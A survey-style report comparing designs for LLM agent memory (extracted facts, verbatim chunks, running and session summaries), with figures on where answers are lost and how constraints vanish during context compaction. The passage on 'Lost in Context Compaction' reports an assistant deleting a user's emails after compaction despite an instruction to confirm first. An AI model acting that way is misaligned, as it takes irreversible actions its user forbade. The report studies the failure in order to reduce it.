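When the agent that relied on the summary failed, its answer was often nearly right. Asked about coding style, it replied that the user "prefers a consistent code style with type hints", which omits "everywhere". Strict matching on wording counts that as a failure, though a person might accept it. The strictness is fair for instructions, because a programmer who asked for type hints everywhere will notice if only half the files have them. A looser measure of word overlap raised the summary's score only to 19%.

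Storing facts and storing chunks gave nearly the same results on exact wording, differing by four facts out of 200, but storing facts did much better on the linking questions. Larger chunks improved the simpler search, but only to 63%.

This was the extractor's best case because each planted fact was a self-contained statement, made once, that fitted one of the entry types CogCanvas looks for. The extractor had nothing to interpret and little reason to skip anything. The perfect scores for Zahn and Chana's Knowledge Objects came from similarly tidy data. Conversation is messier, and in LoCoMo, for example, CogCanvas missed that a speaker named Caroline is single, which is implied by the context but never stated.

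An agent that records order numbers, measurements or settings from a form therefore has a task closer to recalling the planted facts than to LoCoMo, and a store of facts may suit it well. Ruth's messages mix both kinds of information. An extractor would catch her deposit but may miss her reason for moving the dinner.

### Facts that stay close to the text

If extraction fails because it discards wording, extraction that keeps more of the wording might fix the problem. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Zhou and Han, 2025) introduced EMem, in which a model breaks the conversation into short statements of events, nearly in the original words. The model replaces pronouns with names and records which turn each statement came from. EMem scored 78.0% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini as the reader.

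Zhou and Han compared EMem with Mem0, Zep and other systems, and with a search over the original text cut into pieces of 4,096 tokens. The search was a weak baseline because it had few pieces to choose from and each one it retrieved contained a lot of irrelevant text. They count about 24,000 tokens in a LoCoMo conversation, which makes only six pieces.

An wrote a version of EMem's statements and stored them in the main system, at about seven per turn compared with 1.3 for CogCanvas's facts. In the same batch of runs, the statements scored 36.5%, the ordinary facts 30.2% and chunks 47.4%. Giving GPT-4o 90 statements instead of 60 produced only one more correct answer out of 699 questions. Staying close to the text evidently helped, but the statements still scored well below the chunks.

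This experiment tested only EMem's statements, not the full system, which also uses a language model to filter the search results. EMem's 78.0% is not comparable to the 65.1% that An's chunks scored on roughly the same questions, because the readers and judges differed.

*Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu et al., 2026) compared extracted facts with raw dialogue, looking separately at how well each helped an agent find evidence and how well each preserved it. The facts made evidence easier to find. A search of the raw dialogue for someone's career returned many sentences that merely mentioned jobs, while the facts, condensed from several turns, led more directly to the evidence. But the facts covered 14.5% less of the wording of the reference answers than the dialogue did. In one case the extractor dropped the word "trans" from a description, so the agent found the right entry but could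 not give the full answer.

Word coverage overstates the loss somewhat, since it counts a reworded fact as missing. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, speakers sometimes name the Pomodoro technique, a way of dividing up working time, and sometimes just describe it as 25 minutes on and 5 minutes off. The extractor did not recognise the description, so its facts were less consistent than they looked. In response, Sun and colleagues searched the facts and then read the dialogue behind them, much as Wu and colleagues had done with their keys. They tested this approach with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano.

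Elaborate notes can also do worse than plain retrieval. Terranova and colleagues compared searching LoCoMo's individual utterances with A-Mem, in which a model writes a note for each utterance, with keywords, tags and links to related notes. With GPT-4o mini, plain search had the higher F1 on every type of question, for example 49.4 against 37.4 on questions that require outside knowledge. With Qwen2.5-7B, A-Mem scored higher on three of the five types, though most scores were too low for either system to be much use. The two systems also used different embedding models, so this comparison is less controlled than An's.

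### A key-value store against summaries

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, August 2026) appears to compare this report's two designs directly. It tested five kinds of memory, including an "external key-value store" and "compression-based summarisation", on 491 questions from three sets of conversations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, both wrote and judged the answers.

| Average over the three sets | Key-value store | Summaries |
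|---|---|---|
| Source turn among the first five memories | 0.792 | 0.556 |
| The same, LoCoMo only | 0.573 | 0.005 or less |

The store also had the best F1 of the five, at 0.156, and the best faithfulness, at 0.354 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores are still poor.

Cherif's key-value store uses embeddings as keys and stores whole turns in their original words rather than extracted facts. In practice, the experiment compares verbatim search with summaries. Its results agree with An's but provide no evidence about storing extracted facts.

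The near-zero score for summaries on LoCoMo is probably also misleading. Cherif's summariser condenses every few turns into a short text, and the agent reads all of those texts plus the last four turns, so the summary of the right turns should be in the prompt. But recall at five counts only the first five memories, and a LoCoMo conversation of nearly 600 turns produces dozens of summaries, so one covering the answer could easily be far down the list. The score can also be too high, because the measure counts a summary as a match for every turn it covers, even if it omits the detail in question. On the two sets with shorter conversations, the averages imply scores of about 0.90 for the store and 0.83 for summaries, a much narrower gap.

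Faithfulness has a similar limitation, because the judge checked each claim against the memories the agent retrieved, not the original conversation. An answer that repeats a mistake in a summary would pass.

### Plain search against twelve memory systems

If verbatim text is so useful, a simple search over it should compete with finished memory products. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, from October 2026, tested this with a system that splits the history into 256-token pieces, finds the 128 closest to the question by embedding, and uses a reranker to select 15. No language model processes the text before the question arrives.

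The plain system scored highest among the memory systems, which included Mem0, EMem and EverMemOS, in six of seven combinations of benchmark and reader model. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, it scored 89.1%, compared with 88.1% for the runner-up, 78.0% for EMem and 66.9% for Mem0. GPT-4o mini scored 72.3% when it read the whole conversation.

Some of these leads are too small to be meaningful. The lead on LongMemEval was 0.13 points, which is less than one question out of 500, and a one-point lead on LoCoMo is well within the error rate of its answer key. The more useful finding is that several elaborate systems did no better than a simple search that takes an afternoon to build. The researchers also reviewed 14 earlier papers in which plain retrieval had lost to memory systems, and found that several had used oversized chunks, too few results or no reranker for the retrieval baseline. EMem's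 comparison, for example, used 4,096-token chunks.

They then changed what the plain system indexed. The test was MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions of four kinds, with GPT-4o mini answering:

| Kind of question | Original text | With atomic facts | With summaries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a detail | 67.9% | 57.3% | 67.5% |
| Learning from examples in the history | 47.7% | 15.4% | 45.9% |
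| Understanding a long text | 31.7% | 21.2% | 29.6% |
| Resolving contradictions | 46.0% | 21.0% | 27.0% |
| **Average** | 48.3% | 28.7% | 42.5% |

Storing facts lowered scores by 19.6 points on average, close to An's figures, but about 8 of those points come from a kind of task that An did not test. In that task, the history contains worked examples and the agent has to pick up the pattern, and splitting the examples into separate statements ruins them as examples. On finding a detail, the task most like Ruth's questions, the loss was 10.6 points. Summaries did little harm on that task but a lot where the history contradicted itself.

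Another comparison changed only the rules for writing to memory. When the researchers converted every update by Mem0's original version into a new entry and ignored every deletion, its accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. The gain is small, probably because only 1.9% of the model's decisions on LoCoMo changed or removed stored text. This suggests that Mem0 lost little when it stopped overwriting entries in April 2026.

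A store of original text leaves more work to the model that reads it, and some models do that work much better than others. The researchers tested three models on questions where a change to one fact alters others that depend on it, and gave them exactly the passages they needed, in order. GPT-4o mini got 1.8% right, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 39.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 82.3%. Results from 2024 models such as GPT-4o mini may therefore understate how useful original text is to an agent today. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only 3.7% of these questions right when it worked from what the plain search returned, and between 3.1% and 9.2% with the seven other memory systems.

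## Whether answers are lost in writing or in looking up

The plain search was mostly responsible for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score of only 3.7%, so that score alone does not show that the model cannot follow a chain of changed facts.

Any single accuracy score has the same ambiguity. Suppose Ruth asks how much the deposit was and her agent gets it wrong. The extractor may never have written down the $400, or the search may have missed it and returned entries about the menu. The right entry may also have reached the prompt, and the model confused the deposit with the total bill. The score counts each case as one wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether a better extractor or a better search would help.

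### Three stored forms and three searches

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) varied both how memories were written and how they were searched in one experiment. LoCoMo's conversations were stored as raw chunks of three turns, as facts extracted in the style of Mem0, and as one summary paragraph per session. Each store was searched by embedding, by keyword, and by a hybrid method in which GPT-5.2 picked the best entries from the results of the other two. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions from the top five entries, and a judge model graded the answers.

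| What the store holds | Embedding | Keyword | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| **Average** | 73.4% | 57.1% | 77.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters most, because the averages differ by 20 points across search methods but by only 3 to 8 points across stored forms. In their grid, however, the best and worst stored forms are 7.8 points apart under both embedding and hybrid search, and 13.3 points apart under keyword search, which is well outside the 3 to 8 point range.

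Most of the 20-point difference comes from keyword search, which did badly on its own. Moving from embedding search to hybrid search adds only 3 to 5 points. An agent that stores session summaries and searches them by embedding would gain 3.2 points by switching to hybrid search and 7.8 points by storing raw chunks instead of summaries.

The comparison is also uneven because the model read five entries regardless of their length. Five chunks total about 420 tokens at LoCoMo's average turn length, while five facts would total about 100 if they were as short as LoCoMo's own observations. This may have lowered the score for facts by a few points, though An found that reading more facts barely helped.

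Yuan and colleagues used three probes to find out why answers were wrong. In the first, a judge model decides which of the five entries are relevant to the question. The second compares the answer with one that GPT-5-mini wrote without memory. The third sorts wrong answers into retrieval failures, utilisation failures (wrong despite a relevant entry in the prompt) and hallucinations that contradict the entries.

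Retrieval failures occurred on 11.4% to 46.3% of all questions, depending on the combination. Utilisation failures occurred on 3.9% to 8.1%, and hallucinations on at most 1.4%. The judge was slightly biased towards retrieval failures. In a check on 200 wrong answers, human annotators labelled 39 as utilisation failures, and the judge classified 16 of those as retrieval failures.

The definition of a retrieval failure is a bigger problem, because it includes cases where the store lacked the detail needed to answer. A summary that had dropped Ruth's $400 would count as a retrieval failure. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what was lost in writing.

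Their figures allow a rough estimate of writing losses, because raw chunks lose almost nothing in writing. Under hybrid search, retrieval failures affected 11.4% of questions with chunks, 15.1% with facts and 18.2% with summaries. The extra 3.7 and 6.8 points might be writing losses, but some forms are also easier to search than others. Under keyword search, summaries had 5.5 points fewer retrieval failures than chunks, although they contained less information. A summary covers a whole session, so it has more words that can match the question.

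### Testing the store before the search

Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, measure writing loss separately. They give the same reader model four different inputs for each question:

- **Truncated history:** the most recent 32,000 tokens of the conversation.
- **Evidence only:** the turns that contain the answer, as marked in the benchmark.
- **Whole store:** everything in memory after writing.
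- **Retrieved memory:** only what the search returned.

Two subtractions then locate the loss:

write gap = score with evidence only − score with whole store

retrieval gap = score with whole store − score with retrieved memory

Suppose the reader is tested on 100 questions about conversations like Ruth's. It gets 30 right from the truncated history, 80 from the evidence, 55 from the whole store and 45 from the retrieved memory. The write gap is 80 − 55 = 25 and the retrieval gap is 55 − 45 = 10, which together account for the drop of 35 from 80 to 45. Neither gap includes the 20 questions that the reader missed even with the evidence. The truncated history score isn't in the formulas, but it shows how well the reader does without a memory system.

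Yu, Lin and Wu call the larger gap the bottleneck if it exceeds the other by more than two points, and otherwise call the result mixed. Here the bottleneck is writing. Another memory might have the same final score of 45 but score 75 when the model reads the whole store. That memory would have lost 5 questions in writing and 30 in retrieval, so its owner should work on the search.

They ran this test on LongMemEval's 500 questions with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as readers. Every memory had to fit a history of about 121,000 tokens into 5,000. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word. Three of the baselines were reimplementations of published designs: MemoryBank, which ranks memories by importance and age, MemWalker, which builds a tree of summaries, and ReadAgent, which writes a short gist of each session. Averaged over the readers,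 the results were:

| Memory | Whole store | Retrieved | Write gap | Retrieval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 22% | 18% | 31 | 4 |
| Sentences picked by simple rules | 26% | 22% | 27 | 4 |
| MemoryBank | 30% | 25% | 23 | 5 |
| MemWalker | 35% | 27% | 18 | 8 |
| ReadAgent | 43% | 35% | 10 | 8 |
| Session summaries by GPT-5.2 | 44% | 38% | 9 | 6 |
| Question-predicting writer | 49% | 42% | 4 | 7 |

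Readers scored 53% when given only the evidence and 18% when given the truncated history. Even with the evidence, they missed 47% of the questions, no doubt partly because the word-for-word scoring rejects correct answers that use other words. All six baselines lost more answers in writing than in retrieval. The difference was larger than any reasonable margin of error for the first four in the table, but small for ReadAgent and the session summaries.

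The 31-point write gap for raw chunks comes mostly from the storage cap. When the store was full, the program deleted the oldest chunks, so about 96% of the history was gone before any question was asked. Disk storage is cheap, so a chunk store in practice would not need such a small cap.

The chunk scores are also hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. The chunk store, capped at 20,000 tokens, scored 37% when the reader saw all of it. The truncated history, which should contain the same recent text and 12,000 tokens more, scored 18%. Extra text can distract a model, but it seems unlikely to halve the score, so the absolute scores for chunks deserve little weight.

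The method works best for stores small enough to read in one go, because its formula counts the reader's trouble with long text as a writing loss. GPT-4o scored 26 points lower on LongMemEval's full histories than on the relevant chats alone, so a store that kept every word would show a write gap of that size despite losing nothing.

### Predicting the questions

The last row of the table is Yu, Lin and Wu's own remedy, which they call Expected Predictive Compression. Since the writer cannot see the question, it guesses. For each session:

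1. A model writes five questions that somebody might later ask about the session.
2. The model finds the shortest piece of evidence that answers each one.
3. The program merges overlapping evidence, scores each piece, and keeps the best ones until the budget runs out.

The score goes up with the number of guessed questions that a piece answers and with the names, dates and numbers it contains, and down if it repeats something already selected:

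score = coverage + 0.5 × specificity − 0.3 × redundancy

From Ruth's March messages, it might produce this entry:

> Likely question: How much deposit did Ruth pay?
> Evidence: $400 to the restaurant
> Source: March session, turn 3

This is close to an entry in a key-value store, with the guessed question as the key and the source as provenance.

With the whole store in the prompt, the question-predicting writer scored 49%, compared with 44% for ordinary session summaries by the same model. It makes two model calls per session and the ordinary summariser makes one, so Yu, Lin and Wu also tested the summariser with a second call to make its text denser. With GPT-5.2 as the reader, the summariser scored 46% with one call and 48% with two, and the question-predicting writer scored 51%. About three of the five points between 46% and 51% therefore came from predicting questions, or at least from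 the format that goes with it.

The advantage from guessing the questions was 11 points with a 2,000-token budget and 1 point with 20,000. This is expected with a memory of fixed size, since guessing matters most when little fits. The advantage also depended on good guesses, with a gain over ordinary summaries of 10 points on questions that resembled a guessed one and 4 points on the others. The writer is instructed to produce questions about names, dates, preferences and changes, which are much the same topics that LongMemEval covers. Ruth's agent would probably guess the question about the deposit, but it might not guess that she would ask what date they had picked originally.

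### How much the size of the store explains

The two studies seem to disagree about where answers are lost, but they used very different stores. Yuan and colleagues mention no cap on the store's size, so the raw chunks held the entire conversation, and an answer could be lost only if the search missed it. Yu, Lin and Wu's memories held about a twenty-fourth of the history, so most of the losses happened before the search began.

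The benchmark made little difference when Yu, Lin and Wu repeated their test on 348 LoCoMo questions with a 2,000-token cap. Chunks had a write gap of 32 points and session summaries had one of 10, nearly the same as on LongMemEval. But when the cap was raised to 10,000 tokens on LongMemEval, the write gap for GPT-5.2's session summaries fell from 9 to 4 points and the retrieval gap rose from 6 to 8, so retrieval became the bottleneck.

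In a third experiment, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) stored each of 48 artificial histories both as raw chunks and as notes written by a model. The answers in the histories were random codes, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B served as writers and readers. To separate losses in writing from losses in looking up, the experiment gave the reader first the exact stored items that held the answer, and then the original event, so the reader did not have to read the whole store.

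| Share of questions | Model-written notes | Raw chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.6% | 55.0% |
| Lost in writing | 46.7% | 0.5% |
| Lost in retrieval | 3.6% | 36.4% |
| Lost in reading | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Most losses happened in writing when the memory stored notes and in retrieval when it stored chunks. The exact shares depend on the set-up, which used random codes that are hard to compress, two small models, and a chunk search with no reranker or keyword search. The readers also received about 111 kilobytes of notes at once, so the note search had few chances to miss an answer. Still, the difference between notes and chunks explains why one research group can blame retrieval and another blame writing without either having made a mistake.

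Where answers are lost also depends on the kind of question. In *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a judge model inspects the whole store as well as the retrieved entries to check whether the fact was stored, whether its important details survived, whether the search returned it, and whether the model used it. Some questions depend on a condition, such as a character who draws elaborate maps only after a negotiation. Summarising tends to remove such conditions, and a store of unshortened conversations did comparatively well on these questions. The same store did comparatively badly on questions that need several scattered facts, because it had the facts but the search did not return them all. For example, a user mentions a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat in separate conversations, then asks which hats to pack.

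An also examined a store of extracted facts, using LoCoMo questions that the agent got right from chunks and wrong from facts. In 58 of these, the wording of the answer appeared in a single turn of the conversation. For 17 of the 58, it appeared nowhere in the store. For another 23, it survived only in a field where the extractor had copied some surrounding text. For the remaining 18, it was in the extracted facts, but the agent missed it when answering. By this count, about 70% of the failures occurred in writing. That overstates the share for the whole benchmark, because An chose questions on which searching the chunks had worked. The count still suggests that some of the failures with facts that Yuan and colleagues attributed to retrieval began in extraction.

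### One running summary or many session summaries

On LoCoMo, Yuan and colleagues' session summaries scored 70.1% with embedding search and 73.3% with hybrid search. An's single running summary scored 5.7%, barely more than keeping only the last five turns.

The question sets differ, since An's 699 questions leave out the 841 about single facts, which are the easiest. Adding those questions would not close the gap, because even if the running summary had answered all 841 correctly, it would have reached 57.2% overall, below the session summaries' worst result of 62.7%.

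The models and judges also differ. An used GPT-4o and a judge that rejected partial answers, while Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and a judge instructed to check whether an answer was correct "or closer to" the reference. Human annotators agreed with 92% of that judge's verdicts, so it was probably not very lenient. The scores for chunks suggest how much all these differences matter. On the same 1,540 questions, excluding keyword search, chunks scored 13 to 16 points higher in Yuan and colleagues' set-up than in An's. That is a large effect, but again far too small to explain the gap between the two studies' results.

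Most of the gap must therefore come from how the summaries were made and read. An's summariser ran every 40 turns, so it rewrote the oldest material about seven times over a conversation. It had to fit about 26,000 tokens into what was probably under 1,000. The model wrote each session summary once, without revising it, so the store held about 27 paragraphs per conversation. The search chose five of them for each question.

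Compression alone lowered scores much less. With the same search and models, storing session summaries instead of raw chunks lowered scores by 7.8 points under both embedding and hybrid search. This drop also includes the effect of searching for longer entries.

Reading everything at once doesn't seem to be the problem either. In Yu, Lin and Wu's test, the reader scored 44% with all the session summaries in its prompt and 38% with only the five that the search picked. The full set of summaries compressed the history about 24 to 1, roughly as much as An's running summary, and the reader still scored 44%, against 53% with the evidence itself. LongMemEval's histories contain a lot of irrelevant chat that a summariser can drop safely, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the problem is repeated rewriting or a poor summariser more than the compression ratio.

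Running summaries also did badly on long streams of records in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026). Agents scored at most 21% with them, against 95–97% when they could also search the full log. None of these studies compared keeping a set of summaries separate with merging the same set, which would show how much merging lowers scores.

Ruth's example suggests that rewriting a summary can lose a good deal of information. If the agent had kept her March summary alongside the May one, it could have answered all four of her questions instead of two.

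## Missing, distorted and outdated memories

The May summary left Ruth's agent unable to tell her the size of the deposit. That is a mild failure if the agent admits it doesn't know. A wrong figure would be worse, because neither Ruth nor the agent would have any reason to check it. Memories go wrong in roughly five ways:

| Kind of error | What Ruth wrote | What the memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | She paid a $400 deposit | Deposit paid |
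| Distortion | Amir cannot eat gluten | Amir prefers to avoid gluten |
| Invention | (nothing about the menu) | The restaurant confirmed a gluten-free menu |
| Wrong attribution | Amir cannot eat gluten | Colin cannot eat gluten |
| Outdated value | The dinner is now on 19 June | The dinner is on 12 June |

A summariser can drop a detail every time it rewrites the summary, while an extractor has only one chance to miss it. *AMBER* (2026) measured how quickly web agents can lose information when they overwrite a short memory at each step. After an agent tried an invalid action, the error message was in its memory one step later in every run, two steps later in 26% of runs and five steps later in 1%. These agents repeated the invalid action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory.

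Distortion is most typical of summaries, which paraphrase by design. An's summariser, for example, dropped "everywhere" from an instruction about type hints. Extractors also drop qualifiers but probably run a greater risk of wrong attribution. Each stored fact has to stand alone, so the model must decide whom every "he" refers to, and a later reader cannot see the sentences that would expose a mistake. Invented facts are harder to tie to one design. MemAgent produced its wrong headquarters city while rewriting a memory that the length limit had cut short.

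Outdated values are the typical fault of stores that only add entries. A summariser sees the old and new values together and can replace the old one, but it doesn't always do so. *KEEPER* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household. The agent's memory placed it in the bathroom with a pot that held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The rewritten memory corrected the room but kept the old claim about the pot, which lasted through several more rewrites. The recorded room later became wrong again.

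### Lost instructions

If Ruth asks about the deposit and the memory lacks it, the omission becomes apparent. If she had also told the agent in March not to contact the restaurant without asking her, and the memory had dropped that instruction, no later question would reveal this.

Zahn and Chana tested this kind of loss as well as the loss of drug facts. They worked 20 project constraints into an 88-turn conversation of 23,000 characters and stated each one once, in passing. All of them departed from common practice, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, or retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. They then compacted the conversation, added more work, and compacted again. The results are averages over five runs:

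| Compactions | Total compression | Constraints kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 to 1 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 to 1 | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The first compaction lost no constraint outright, although a first rewrite usually has the most text to discard. The summary's length is a likely explanation. If the ratios refer to the original conversation, the first summary had about 2,600 characters, or 130 per constraint. The third had about 740, or 37 per constraint, and it also had to describe the work.

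Claude admitted ignorance in all 12 cases where its summary lacked a drug fact, but someone had asked for the fact each time. When a constraint was lost, the model used the common default instead. It would write code that retries three times, and only someone who remembered the client's request would notice the mistake.

Zahn and Chana's key-value store kept all 20 constraints. But as with Amir's diet, something has to prompt the agent to look up the relevant constraint before it writes a retry loop.

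In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions of this kind, which they call side constraints, after a reported accident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, said that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, had begun deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asks the agent to suggest emails to delete and adds "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passes 100,000 tokens, the program compacts it with Pi's summarising instructions. The user then sends a message that does not authorise any deletion, such as "continue".

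The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing from the summary (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions probably came from 20 summaries with five follow-up messages each.

Repeating the constraint right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also distorted the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. That error could still mislead an agent that had been reminded of the constraint.

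In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints of five types and inserted them into histories of about 100,000 tokens, made up of chats, tool use or web research. A judge model checked whether each constraint was still in the compacted text. The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average. LLMLingua-2 kept essentially none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

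Several things affected how many constraints survived:

- **Length:** Some compactors kept about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the history grew.
- **Position:** Summarisers were more likely to keep a constraint near the end of the history, perhaps because it was closer to the instruction to summarise.
- **Wording:** Calling a constraint important raised retention in the tool-use histories from 24% to 38% with the best open compactor.
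- **Type:** Rules about how to work fared worst. Preferences did relatively well, but even the best compactor lost nearly two-thirds of them.

Inserted constraints may be easier to lose than real ones because nothing else in the history refers to them, so Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

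They then had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages, copy any constraint into a separate list, and attach the list to the summary. To measure compliance, they gave the agent a choice between two answers, only one of which respected the constraint:

| History | Kept by the summary | Kept by the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
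| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The list stores extracted facts, and the agent reads all of them every time without searching. This suits instructions, which are few and short and apply whether or not a question mentions them. But the extractor only adds to the list, so an instruction that the user later withdrew would presumably stay on it.

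Ordinary benchmarks can miss these losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), programming agents with million-token windows scored about the same whether the program forced them to compact at 160,000 tokens, 380,000 tokens or somewhere in between. They could reread their files, and the summary kept the goal. But about one in three rules that existed only in the conversation was missing after the first compaction, and two in three were missing after the tenth. If each compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, only 2% would have been left after ten, so rules that made it into the first summary were much more likely to last. In real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

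### Answers without evidence

When the memory lacks an answer, the agent should say so. An tested this on LoCoMo's 446 unanswerable questions. The agent declined to answer 6.5% of them when it searched verbatim chunks and 15.0% when it searched extracted facts.

These questions resemble something the conversation does contain. Suppose someone asks Ruth's agent what Colin cannot eat. A search of the original text would return the message about Amir, and the model might well answer "gluten". The fact store held less, so it was less likely to return something that looked like an answer. An concludes that storing less, rather than extracting better, raises scores on this test.

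In one extreme case, the agent that kept only the last five turns refused 93% of LongMemEval's unanswerable questions but got only 12% of the whole benchmark right. Refusal rates are therefore useful only alongside accuracy on answerable questions. An tried three ways to make the agent refuse more often, and each lowered that accuracy.

The way the agent reads its memory also affects how often it correctly refuses to answer. On the 30 unanswerable questions in LongMemEval, a plain search over chunks led to 21 correct refusals, while the main system, which also stored chunks, produced 14.

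An agent that guesses may be right, and an ordinary accuracy score counts the guess as a success. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with logs of device events. In each of 203 cases, the part of the log the model could see fit two complete histories that led to different answers, so it could not settle the question. Qwen3-32B still matched the benchmark's answer key in 87 cases (43%) and abstained properly in seven. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the key in 85 cases and abstained in 21.

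A simple formula shows how much this can inflate a score. Let *s* be the share of questions whose evidence is still in memory, *a* the accuracy on those, and *g* the rate of lucky answers on the rest:

accuracy = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*g*

If the memory has kept the evidence for half the questions, and the agent correctly answers 90% of those and 43% (*g*) of the rest, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.215, or 66.5%. Nearly a third of its correct answers then have no support in the memory.

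*Sufficient Context* (2024) lists some reasons a model may answer correctly even when the context lacks the necessary information. The question may allow only yes or no, or have few plausible answers, or the model may know the answer from training. For example, the answer to "did we book the restaurant?" is easier to guess than Ruth's $400.

Yao and colleagues saw the effect on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia text. Among true claims whose evidence kept at most a fifth of its content words, gpt-6-luna still called 56.0% supported when LLMLingua-2 had deleted the words, compared with 26.8% when random sentences were deleted. Some of the 56.0% may be justified, since a name and a date can be enough to support a short claim. Others probably come from what the model learned in training.

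Yao and colleagues then changed the scoring so that the right answer was the original label if the compacted text still held all the evidence for a claim, and "not enough info" if it held none. Keeping the sentences that mattered for a known claim had beaten random deletion by 25.2 points on the original labels, but under the new scoring it scored 1.0 point lower, well within the margin of error. They could not judge LLMLingua-2 by the same rule, because it left part of the evidence in place for 99% of the claims.

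Accuracy measures whether an answer is true, and faithfulness measures whether the memory supports it. The two differ most easily on public facts such as those in FEVER, which a model may know without the memory. A model has less outside knowledge of private facts like Ruth's, although it can still guess between two dates.

A reader meant to reject unsupported claims will also reject a true claim if compaction has deleted the evidence for it. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the claim was false or its evidence was no longer in memory.

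### When a fact changes

When Ruth moves the dinner, a store that replaces the old date has to pick the right entry. Murshed tested a store in which, for each new statement, a model chose whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five nearest entries. Over 329 statements, it made 147 deletions and 88 rewrites. Outdated answers fell to 1.3%, but the model also deleted facts about other people and things that the new statement did not concern. For 13.3% of the facts, the search results contained no version, old or new.

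A store that only adds entries keeps old values alongside new ones. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents given both sometimes averaged them, sometimes asked the user, and sometimes picked the old one.

Old entries can make an agent worse than one with no memory at all. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, ran a simulated agent through 160 tasks in which it had to choose a tool that the environment would accept. Partway through, the accepted tool changed without notice. They repeated the test with real files, and again with a user whose preferences reversed. These are the success rates after the reversal:

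| Test | Memory that only adds | No memory | Memory that retires contradicted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |

An outdated entry still matches the subject of the query, so the search keeps returning it. An agent without memory at least tries something else. Agents without memory scored high in the preference test, which shows that those tasks hardly needed it.

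TEPA, their own design, gives each entry a status. It counts the times *s* that later evidence agreed with an entry and the times *f* that it disagreed, and estimates the chance that the entry still holds:

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

When *q* falls below 0.3, the entry moves to an archive that ordinary searches skip. By this rule alone, an entry confirmed ten times would need 25 contradictions before it moved. TEPA therefore also retires an entry that has failed most of its recent tests, which can take as few as three outcomes.

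In these three tests a fixed program used the memory, so they don't show whether a language model would trust an outdated entry as blindly. Some evidence suggests that models do. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to find its way past lethal squares. It succeeded 14.4% of the time when it trusted a memory of a layout that had since changed, and 28.8% of the time when it had no memory.

TEPA's advantage also depends on how the agent learns of a change. On MemoryAgentBench questions whose history states each new fact outright, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.3% correctly with a store that only added entries. It answered 89.0% correctly both with TEPA and with a store that overwrote old values.

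All these remedies need a key that matches the new fact to the old one. *MoM* (2026) points out that databases can safely mark old values as superseded because their keys come from a fixed schema, their writer is correct, and their reader can scan everything. None of these conditions holds for an agent's memory.

Summaries fail differently. In *When Does Memory Help?*, a summary the model rewrote after every episode handled revised facts well, since each rewrite replaced the old value. *Supersede* (2026) reports much weaker results on LongMemEval's questions about updated information, where GPT-5.4 got 92% right from the full history and 77% from a short memory it wrote itself. When asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, the model replied that it had no information about her, though the answer was the suburbs. The summary had dropped the fact altogether rather than blending the old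 value with the new one. Summaries may have done worse on LongMemEval because its chats are unrelated.

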